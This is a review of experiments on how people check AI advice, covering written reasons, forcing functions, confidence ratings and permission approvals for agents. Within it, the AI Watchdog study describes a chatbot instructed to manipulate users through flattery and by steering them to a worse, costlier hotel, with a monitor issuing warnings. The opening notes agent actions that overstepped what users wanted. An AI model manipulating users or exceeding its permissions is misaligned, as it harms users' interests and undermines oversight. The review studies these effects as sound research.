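AI agents can ask for permission many times in one task, for example before changing a file or running a command on the user's computer. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe users who tire of these requests and either approve everything blindly or switch the requests off. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, and found that how closely people check an agent depends on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the possible consequences. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may only have been tired. Asking users to write rules in advance may be no safer. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules written by the users blocked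 fewer of the actions that went too far than case-by-case approval or review by an AI model did. Even so, a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

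## Experiments that require a written reason for accepting or rejecting AI advice

Researchers can seldom tell from a working system's records whether asking for a reason improves decisions, because nobody knows for certain which decisions were right. They can get around this by planting advice they know is bad. When Tao and colleagues did so in a university class, students who had to write reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who only clicked, though many of the written reasons had little substance.

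### Eight suggestions for a class proposal

The students were taking a data science course at an American university. They had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using educational data to test their side of a debate about teaching. The language model GPT-4.1 then wrote eight suggestions for each proposal. The suggestions fitted each student's own draft, but everyone got the same mix in the same order, with four sound suggestions and four that had these flaws:

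| Part of the proposal | Flaw in the suggestion |
| --- | --- |
| Theory | An invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references |
| Data | A data source irrelevant to the proposal |
| Analysis | An illogical interpretation of possible results |
| Structure | A hypothesis placed after a long background section |

The researchers checked a sample of 152 suggestions and found that 147 were as intended, including all the flawed ones.

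The instructors described the exercise as preparation for a class discussion and didn't tell students to look for mistakes, although a note on the screen warned that AI content can contain mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups. One group accepted or rejected each of eight suggestions and typed a brief reason for each decision. Another made the same decisions without giving reasons. The third could accept all the suggestions with one click, as in many commercial tools.

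| | Reasons required (64 students) | Decisions only (65) | One-click option (62) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 41% | 65% | – |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 86% | 81% | – |
| Students who accepted all eight | 15.6% | 30.8% | 32.3% |
| Median decision time, students who accepted all eight | 123 seconds | 53 seconds | – |
| Median decision time, other students | 297 seconds | 121 seconds | – |

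(The one-click column has gaps partly because a software error stopped students in that group from choosing several suggestions individually.)

Because half the suggestions were flawed, these figures mean that students made the right decision about 73% of the time with reasons and 58% without. Almost all the reliable improvement came from students rejecting more flawed suggestions. Acceptance fell significantly for each of the four flaws, while the small rise for sound suggestions could easily be due to chance.

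The number of students who accepted every suggestion fell from 20 to 10, a change that was not quite statistically significant (p = .068). Even if the fall was real, it can't account for the whole improvement. If the prompt had led 15 in every 100 students to reject all four flawed suggestions instead of accepting everything, acceptance of flawed suggestions would have fallen by 15 percentage points, but it fell by 24. The prompt probably also improved the decisions of students who would have rejected at least one suggestion without it.

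Making students decide on each suggestion separately seems to have had little effect by itself. About as many students accepted everything in that group as in the one-click group, although Tao and colleagues had expected separate decisions to help. Similarly, in the survey experiments on splitting up grids, showing items one at a time did not reliably make answers more accurate.

### What the students wrote

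Tao and colleagues analysed the 256 reasons students gave for accepting or rejecting flawed suggestions. When students accepted a suggestion, they most often gave vague approval, such as "stronger evidence". Others relied on a general rule without applying it to their own proposal. One student accepted the invented theory with the reason "extra evidence always nice". Seven students accepted the bad structure for the reason the AI had given, such as better flow or readability. Students who accepted all eight suggestions usually wrote short, superficial reasons, and some repeated the same one.

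The reasons for rejecting flawed suggestions were often better, but they didn't always identify the flaw. Twenty-two students identified the flaw in the illogical interpretation. Only 14 questioned whether the invented theory or its references were genuine, and a few of them had tried to look up the source or noticed that the theory contradicted what they knew about learning. Twenty-four students objected that the theory was irrelevant to their argument or went against it, and 18 of them gave no other reason.

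Some of those 18 students made the right decision for a reason that could mislead them in other cases. A good proposal often discusses a theory that challenges its argument, so a student who rejects every such theory will sometimes reject good advice. A reason can therefore be specific and sincere without showing that the student can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Students were asked for brief reasons, which may also have made their reasons look more careless than they were. A student who writes three words when asked to be brief may just be following instructions. Welzel and Vincent (2026) had a similar problem in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* when they piloted a study of writing with AI. Five people worked under time limits, were asked for "brief" or "short" responses, and wrote superficial answers. The researchers then removed the time limits and that wording, and added a small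 bonus for fuller reflections. They made these changes together, so the pilot can't show which one mattered.

### Thin reasons and better decisions

Much of this behaviour looks like satisficing. "Stronger evidence" would fit almost any suggestion to add a source, so a student could write it without judging the particular suggestion. The response times also suggest satisficing. In the group that gave no reasons, students who accepted every suggestion spent less than seven seconds on each. A typical student could read about 33 words in that time, but would have no time left to think.

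Students who accepted every suggestion and gave reasons took 123 seconds, about as long as the more selective students who only clicked. But those who accepted every suggestion also had to type eight reasons in that time, so they probably spent less of it judging the suggestions.

The improvement in decisions is harder to explain as satisficing. Students had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, and accepting was probably easier to explain because they could repeat the AI's argument. If they had cared only about saving effort, the prompt should have made them accept more suggestions, but they accepted fewer flawed ones.

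One explanation is that expecting to give a reason made students examine the suggestions more carefully, even if they then wrote little down.

A less surprising explanation, also consistent with the results, is that the prompt helped only the students who took it seriously. Perhaps half the students wrote careful reasons and made much better decisions, while the other half typed "it's reasonable" and decided no better than before. The averages would still show both thin reasons and better decisions. Tao and colleagues did not report whether students who wrote thin reasons also made better decisions than they would have without the prompt.

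Researchers could measure how carefully all students answer an unrelated written question before the experiment. If the careless half also accepted fewer flawed suggestions when they had to give reasons, the prompt would have improved decisions despite perfunctory answers. Comparing careful and careless writers only within the group that gave reasons wouldn't show this, because careful writers may be better judges anyway.

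### Time, suspicion and artificial conditions

The extra time spent typing could have helped students regardless of what they typed. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, those who gave reasons took about 22 seconds longer per suggestion. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, making people wait 30 seconds for the advice did not differ significantly from making them answer first. Tao and colleagues suggest adding a group that writes something of similar length without evaluating the suggestion. If that group also rejected more of the flawed suggestions, a simple delay might be enough.

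People may also take a request for reasons as a hint that some of the suggestions are bad. Tao and colleagues doubt that suspicion explains the result, since students didn't reject more of the sound suggestions. This rules out general distrust, but suspicion could still have led students to check the suggestions more carefully and reject only the bad ones. That effect might fade once people had seen the same prompt on hundreds of good suggestions.

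The experiment also had far more bad advice than a normal AI tool would give, so the prompt may be less worthwhile in practice. If writing a reason adds 22 seconds per suggestion and reduces acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points, a user avoids about one mistake for every 3 minutes of extra work when half the suggestions are flawed, but one for every 31 minutes when 5% are. The benefit would be even smaller if users became less watchful when mistakes were rare.

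The students took part in one ungraded session of one course, and nobody assessed whether their revised proposals were better. Tao and colleagues think grading the exercise might have strengthened the effect by giving students more reason to try. Grading could also have encouraged students to write reasons that would impress a teacher, as survey respondents sometimes give answers that make themselves look better when researchers ask them to try harder.

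### Other ways to make people think

Buçinca and colleagues' 2021 experiment, which used advice about meals, is still the usual starting point for work on cognitive forcing functions. Current AI tools often produce long documents that take much more work to check. Ghosh and colleagues' experiment on AI writing plans is closer to this kind of use. Its 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which was repeated in the corresponding draft.

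Before giving a final judgment, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered what-if questions about its most important step, a third answered both sets, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". All participants then wrote feedback on the AI's work and could earn a bonus if the feedback was good.

People who answered the questions about assumptions overlooked significantly fewer planted errors than people who answered the what-if questions (p = .008), but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the choice of question matters than that asking a question is better than asking none. Dropouts may also have affected the comparison. The researchers assigned people to groups in rotation, but only 45 finished in the assumptions group, compared with 60 in the control group. If impatient people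 were more likely to quit, those who stayed would look more careful.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the simple averages. It links the questions about assumptions to 55% lower odds of accurate feedback than in the control group, although the assumptions group had the highest average accuracy. It also ranks the what-if group as the most accurate instead of the least, and finds accurate feedback more likely, rather than less likely, on tasks with errors. One possible explanation is that the adjusted model was mistakenly set up to predict *inaccurate* feedback. In that case, the questions about assumptions helped compared with no questions; otherwise, they did harm. This experiment isn't a sound basis for choosing a prompt until someone resolves the discrepancy.

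*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, provides clearer evidence for asking people to reason before they see the advice. Some trainees had to settle on a teaching plan and a rationale for it before seeing the AI's recommendation, while others saw the recommendation first. When the AI was wrong, those who had made their own plan first produced more accurate final plans with better rationales, and were less likely to repeat the bad advice. Those who saw misleading advice first did worse than people who had no AI.

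Users who must give a rationale before seeing the AI's advice can't borrow its argument, as some of Tao and colleagues' students did, and they have something to compare with its answer. But in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, people who answered first often abandoned correct answers when the AI disagreed. Unlike these participants, the trainee teachers had to explain why they had chosen a plan, which may have made them more willing to defend it. Another difference is that Schlicker and colleagues had told participants that the AI was 96% accurate.

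Designers can also hold back part of the AI's explanation so that users have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on incorrect answers compared with no explanation, but *AI Watchdog* notes that they worked less well than full explanations. It also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

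These results suggest that making advice easier to check can work better than making users struggle with it. This fits satisficing theory, which predicts that people work more carefully on easier tasks.

### Whether people who enjoy thinking benefit more

Forcing functions may help some people much more than others. Buçinca and colleagues found smaller benefits among people with a low need for cognition. In a psychiatric study by Vejandla and colleagues, cited by *AI Watchdog*, the three forcing steps failed particularly in that group. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that a larger experiment on people's scepticism about ChatGPT's answers found an effect similar to the one Buçinca and colleagues found.

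Satisficing theory treats need for cognition as a source of motivation, so it correctly predicts that people who have more of it will usually try harder. It doesn't obviously predict that they will gain more from a forcing function. In fact, Krosnick's formula suggests the opposite if the step increases everyone's motivation by the same proportion. Take a task with a difficulty of 2 and people with an ability of 2, and suppose that the step doubles their motivation. (The numbers are again invented.)

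| Motivation before | Motivation after | Tendency to satisfice before | Tendency to satisfice after | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The less motivated person improves twice as much, because that person was satisficing more to begin with. If reducing satisficing improves decisions, forcing functions should mainly help people who don't enjoy thinking.

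The formula can fit the experiments only if the step raises motivation more in people who already like to think. This is plausible, because a tool can make users wait or type but can't make them think about the advice. People who enjoy thinking may use the pause to examine it, while others may just wait. The promise that Conrad and colleagues asked survey respondents to make similarly improved arithmetic mainly among college graduates. But the theory doesn't specify who will respond to a prompt this way, so it can explain the pattern but didn't predict it.

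The evidence that forcing functions widen the gap is also weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites work in which people with a high need for cognition made better decisions with AI in general and gained more from explanations that came without a recommendation. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that earlier studies disagree about whether people high and low in the trait differ only when a tool uses forcing functions. To show that a forcing function causes the gap, researchers need to measure its effect separately for each group, rather than just compare the groups' final scores.

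Ghosh and colleagues measured the trait and found only a marginal link with accurate feedback. That link is weak evidence because it came from the same adjusted analysis that produced the result whose direction is in doubt.

Tao and colleagues didn't measure need for cognition, but they raise a similar concern about knowledge. Students who already knew the theories of learning could use the prompt to recognise an invented one, while others might think hard and still miss it. In Krosnick's terms, this would be a difference in ability rather than motivation. Asking students to think harder won't supply missing knowledge, but a link to a library catalogue would at least let them check whether a reference exists.

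People who enjoy thinking don't necessarily enjoy these prompts. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* reports that, in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people with a high need for cognition trusted and liked forcing functions less than simple explanations. Some of the people who benefit most from a prompt may therefore switch it off if they can.

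### Many prompts in a row

Users of a work tool would have to write far more than the eight reasons each student wrote. Experiments that required many reasons over time would show whether the benefit lasts, but most studies of AI advice cover one short session. The antibiotic trial lasted 18 months, but its clinicians were justifying their own prescriptions. Tao and colleagues describe a teaching programme by Alshehri and colleagues in which students logged the AI suggestions they had accepted or rejected and why. The students' writing became more fluent, and they reported better critical thinking. However, the programme also taught them how to work with AI, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with writing reasons.

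The *AI Watchdog* experiment comes closest to a test of repeated written replies. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that had instructions to manipulate them at ten points. For example, it flattered them before making a suggestion, or described one hotel much more warmly than another. A separate program watched the conversation and could warn them through a cartoon dog that barked. The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups:

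| Group | How often people followed the chatbot's steering |
| --- | --- |
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warnings that people could dismiss had a significant effect compared with no warning. Requiring a reply brought no detectable benefit. The results slightly favored the dismissible warnings, but the two kinds of warning didn't differ significantly. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

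This seems to conflict with Tao and colleagues' result, but the prompts worked differently. Their students had to explain a decision, which required them to make one. The *AI Watchdog* participants had to answer a question about the conversation before it could continue, and they made their choice afterwards. The software accepted any answer of any length, so someone could type "ok" to dismiss the dog and then take the chatbot's advice.

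False alarms may also have made the replies seem pointless. Based on the program's error rates, each person who had to reply would have received about a dozen warnings, about 30% of them when the chatbot had no instruction to manipulate. A person who has just explained why a harmless message is harmless may put less effort into the next reply. But people who could dismiss the warnings had about as many false alarms and still followed the chatbot less often than people who had no warnings.

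Following the chatbot less often isn't always a better decision, because a suggestion can be good even if flattery comes before it. The hotel choice is a clearer test, because the hotel the chatbot favoured had lower ratings and a higher price. Half the people without warnings chose it, compared with 13% of those with warnings they could dismiss.

The researchers didn't analyse what people wrote, so the experiment can't show whether the replies became perfunctory. They also don't report whether the warnings worked less well as the conversation went on. Both would be easy to measure by giving people 100 suggestions, with the flawed ones spread evenly, and comparing the reasons and decisions at the start with those at the end. Satisficing theory predicts that the reasons will get shorter. A designer would care more about whether the decisions also get worse.

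People may also have AI write their reasons, as some already do with survey answers. Neither Tao and colleagues nor *AI Watchdog* measured this. It was possible in the class, where 46% of students said they had used AI while drafting their proposals. Welzel and Vincent told the 54 participants in their main study not to use outside AI tools, but excluded seven of them (13%) after pasted text and completion times suggested that they had. The participants were writing about a short story, and people may be more willing to use AI for the tedious task of justifying a decision in a text box.

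Requiring a written reason could even increase overreliance if a student asks a chatbot why a suggestion is good before judging it, because the student then has a second argument for bad advice. An experiment could test this by letting a randomly chosen half of users generate their reasons with one click and comparing how many flawed suggestions each half accepts.

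## Experiments that ask for a confidence rating alongside AI advice

Users have little reason to ask a chatbot to choose their confidence rating for them, because giving one takes a single click. But a careless 4 out of 5 looks the same as a considered one. To find out whether users mean their ratings, researchers have to check how the ratings vary and whether they predict anything.

### Careless ratings

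A user who doesn't want to think might give the same rating every time, or leave a slider at its starting value of 75%. Starting the slider with no value would force a click, but users could still click the same spot each time. As with straightlining in surveys, identical ratings can also be accurate, since a user may be equally sure about every suggestion.

Percentages allow two more shortcuts, one of which is to answer 50%. When surveys asked people for the chance of unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, suspiciously many gave that answer. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this to the format of the question. People who had to supply their own number sometimes used 50% to mean "fifty-fifty", as in having no idea. The excess disappeared when the scale listed the possible answers.

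The meaning of a 50% rating depends on the question. A student who guesses whether to accept a suggestion has an even chance of being right, so 50% is an accurate rating. But if a tool asks how likely a reference is to be invented, and few references are, 50% is a bad estimate from someone who may only mean "I don't know". Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and also asked whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know the chances. An AI tool could also ask users whether their rating is a good estimate or they don't know.

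The other shortcut is rounding. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) found strong evidence of it in a large American survey, where some people rounded much more than others. The paper proposed using a person's answers to other questions to judge how precise each answer is. For example, a 50 could mean anything from 25 to 75 if the user has only ever typed 0, 50 or 100, but it probably means something close to 50 if the user often types numbers like 35 and 85.

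Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, found that people's rounding patterns were quite stable between 2002 and 2014. That looks more like a personal habit than a passing loss of motivation, although survey researchers often treat rounding as a sign of low effort, as *Video in Survey Interviews* does. About half of respondents also rounded less near 0 and 100 than in the middle, while about 5% did the opposite. Someone who distinguishes 2% from 5% but rounds 48% to 50% is probably paying attention.

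### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy. If a user is 80% confident in each of ten decisions, about eight of them should be right. To measure miscalibration, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, grouped decisions by confidence and found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

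The table applies this to two invented users who each make 20 decisions and get 12 right.

| User | Confidence | Right decisions | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% every time | 12 of 20 | 0 points |
| B | 90% for ten decisions | 8 of 10 | 20 points |
| | 70% for the other ten | 4 of 10 | |

User A is perfectly calibrated, yet may have clicked 60% without thinking. User B is overconfident, but B's ratings are more useful. A colleague with time to check ten of B's decisions could check those with the lower rating and catch six of the eight mistakes. Checking ten of A's decisions would catch four on average, because A's ratings don't show which decisions are more likely to be wrong. A good calibration score is therefore weak evidence that someone thought about their ratings.

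Many AI tools use a scale from 1 to 5, which can't be checked for calibration in this way because a 4 doesn't stand for any particular percentage. Researchers can still check whether people are right more often when they give higher ratings.

### Whether ratings predict what users do

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants solving visual puzzles adopted a conflicting answer from the AI in 81.8% of cases when they rated their confidence 1, but in only 35.9% when they rated it 5. This gap is the clearest sign that users mean their ratings, since the two figures should have been about the same if participants had chosen ratings at random. Each extra point of confidence went with 42% lower odds of switching, even after controlling for whether the participant and the AI were right.

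The analysis covered only 206 disagreements among 27 master's students, or about eight each, and the researchers did not plan it until after the experiment. A figure of 81.8% could represent as few as 9 cases out of 11.

The result also doesn't show that individuals adjusted their ratings to the puzzle. Suppose timid participants always rated their confidence 1 and usually switched, while bold ones always rated it 5 and rarely switched. The ratings would predict switching even though nobody changed their rating. Researchers could rule this out by comparing each person's decisions at high and low confidence.

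In the first experiment of *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, a larger sample of 200 Americans planned four events, such as a camping trip, and could ask to see an AI's plan. Before each event, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. People who were more confident in themselves asked for the AI's plan less often, and people who were more confident in the AI asked for it more often. Because the two ratings predicted opposite behaviour, participants can't all have given the same number for both.

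The ratings were less useful for predicting whether people would notice the AI's mistakes than for predicting whether they would rely on it. The researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan. People who asked for the AI's version included the step in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for people who didn't ask. Neither confidence rating predicted who would include the step, although so few people included it that a link would have been hard to detect.

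### When average confidence barely changes

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to evaluate an AI fact-checker. For each of eight claims, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or say that more research was needed, then rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 7. One group saw explanations of the AI's verdict, another saw explanations of its uncertainty, and a third saw no real explanation. Average confidence in the three groups was 5.70, 5.78 and 5.78. The study is also a chapter of Sun's (2026) thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

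Such similar averages might suggest that people clicked 6 without thinking. But the type of explanation didn't significantly affect how often they used the AI's verdict either, so there was no obvious reason for their confidence to differ. The differences between claims are more informative:

| | Used the AI's verdict | Average confidence in the three groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI was right | 73% | 5.80 to 5.86 |
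| AI was wrong | 36% | 5.59 to 5.76 |
| AI showed high certainty | 63% | 5.87 to 5.88 |
| AI showed low certainty | 47% | 5.52 to 5.68 |

Confidence was significantly higher when the AI was right and when it showed high certainty, but the differences were tiny compared with the changes in what people decided. The wording of the question may explain this, since someone who doubts the AI's verdict can be very confident that more research is needed, so a rating of 6 makes sense for either decision. Participants also don't seem to have been careless in general, since 64% opened both pieces of evidence for every claim.

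A student who rejects a suggestion because they can't judge it may be quite confident that rejecting it was the safe choice. A designer who wants to know how sure users are about a suggestion should therefore ask about the suggestion rather than about the decision to accept or reject it.

### Confidence that comes from the AI

A confidence rating given after AI advice partly reflects that advice, so it can change from case to case and still reveal little about the user's own judgment. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), people's confidence rose by 0.38 points on average when the AI agreed with their first answer and fell by 0.42 when it disagreed. Adjusting confidence this way is sensible if the AI is usually right.

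People may also copy the AI's level of confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict incomes in three rounds of 40 predictions, first alone, then with an AI that displayed its confidence, then alone again. Participants' confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it in the final round. This can damage calibration, because confidence changes while ability doesn't. The effect was weaker when participants found out straight away whether each decision was right.

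Copying the AI's confidence resembles the way some of Tao and colleagues' students borrowed the AI's argument for their written reasons. A user who sees "83% certain" and enters 83% gives a precise-looking rating without thinking about it. However, the copying may not be a deliberate shortcut, since Li and colleagues cite research that attributes similar convergence between people working together partly to unconscious imitation. Asking for the rating before showing the AI's confidence would prevent direct copying, but the last round of the experiment suggests that earlier cases could still influence the rating.

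Advice can also raise confidence when it shouldn't. In the second event-planning experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive an AI plan or not, and receiving one increased their confidence in both themselves and the AI. In the visual puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37% to 50% but left confidence almost unchanged. Adding an explanation raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without improving accuracy.

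The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports on a more extreme case, an experiment in which people trusted wrong answers from an AI. Access to the advice reduced accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised confidence from 30% to 76%, widening the gap between them from 3 points to 67. A tool that sent only low-confidence decisions for a second check would have missed many of these mistakes.

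*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested several ways to improve how people use a language model's advice. On questions from a law school admission test, a disclaimer about relying on the model was the only one that made people's confidence rise significantly less when they wrongly followed the advice than when they rightly followed it.

### Making ratings more accurate

People can learn to give better ratings. Ma and colleagues asked 241 participants, working without an AI, to predict from short profiles whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Everyone rated their confidence, but three of the four groups got some extra help:

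- One group first had to say which details pointed to the opposite answer, and why their own might be wrong.
- Another bet coins on each prediction.
- The third did a practice session that showed them the right answers and how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

All three groups predicted more accurately than the group without help. Considering the opposite answer and practising with feedback also improved calibration, but betting didn't. Considering the opposite answer is in effect a required reasoning prompt that asks for reasons against the user's answer. Participants found it more mentally demanding.

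Ma and colleagues then tested the feedback session with 117 people who received AI advice. Those who had the session were better calibrated and less likely to end up wrong when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong, so the session didn't reduce overreliance. The session also let them practise with correct answers, so some of their improvement may have come from learning about incomes rather than about their own confidence.

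### Whether asking changes the decision

Ratings could be informative without helping anyone decide. Stopping to consider a rating might also help a user notice a mistake, even if the user then clicks 4 as usual and the rating itself is uninformative.

To test whether asking for a confidence rating helps, researchers have to ask only some participants, chosen at random. Everyone gave ratings in the experiments by Ma and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues, and in the puzzle and event-planning experiments. Schlicker and colleagues asked only half of their doctors and medical students for a rating before the advice, but that half also had to classify the heart sound first, so the two effects can't be separated. There seems to be no experiment on AI advice that varies only whether participants are asked for a rating.

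Psychologists have run such experiments without AI. They call changes in performance caused by measuring it "reactivity". *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reviews mixed results. In one of Double and Birney's own experiments, students who rated their confidence after each visual puzzle solved more puzzles than those who gave no ratings. In another, with older adults, ratings helped people who were confident in their reasoning and hurt those who weren't, even after allowing for differences in ability. Other researchers found no effect, for example on general knowledge questions.

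The wording of the question may explain part of this. *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* found a similar pattern when people rated their confidence about something irrelevant, such as whether two squares were the same colour. Replacing "confident" with "likely" weakened the effect. The question may have reminded people how they felt about their ability without making them think harder about the puzzle. In an AI tool, such a reminder could make unsure users defer to the AI more and confident users resist it more, whether or not the advice was good. Asking "How likely is this suggestion to be right?" might be safer than asking "How confident are you?"

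The timing of the confidence rating also makes a difference. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, briefly showed students two squares filled with dots and asked which had more. In some blocks students only chose left or right. In others they chose among "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right", which combined the decision with a rating. A second experiment added blocks in which students rated their confidence after deciding.

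| | No rating | Rating with the decision | Rating after the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 78% right | 75% right | – |
| Second experiment | 79.2% right | 71.3% right | 79.8% right |

Combining the decision and the confidence rating in one response made decisions worse, while rating confidence afterwards had no detectable effect. These results are a reason to be cautious about saving users a click with buttons such as "definitely accept" and "maybe accept". But the results may not apply to AI tools, because the students saw the dots for only about a sixth of a second, whereas an AI's suggestion stays on the screen for as long as the user needs.

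Asking for an explanation may affect performance more than asking for a rating. Double and Birney's review describes an analysis of 94 studies in which people thought aloud while working on a task. Simply voicing their thoughts didn't affect performance, but having to explain them improved it. This fits Tao and colleagues' finding that students made better decisions when they had to give reasons. However, people who explain themselves aloud often have an experimenter listening, which makes it harder to give a perfunctory answer like "it's reasonable".

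An experiment on AI advice could have everyone answer first and then see the AI's answer, which would sometimes be wrong. A random third would rate their confidence before the advice, another third after their final decision, and the rest not at all. Comparing the groups' final decisions would show whether asking for a rating improves them. The ratings would show whether each person gave lower ratings to the answers they got wrong, and whether they still did so after 50 cases.

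The results might change if the ratings had consequences. If a low rating sent the decision to a colleague or opened a text box, users could learn to give high ratings, just as survey respondents learn to answer "no" to avoid follow-up questions.
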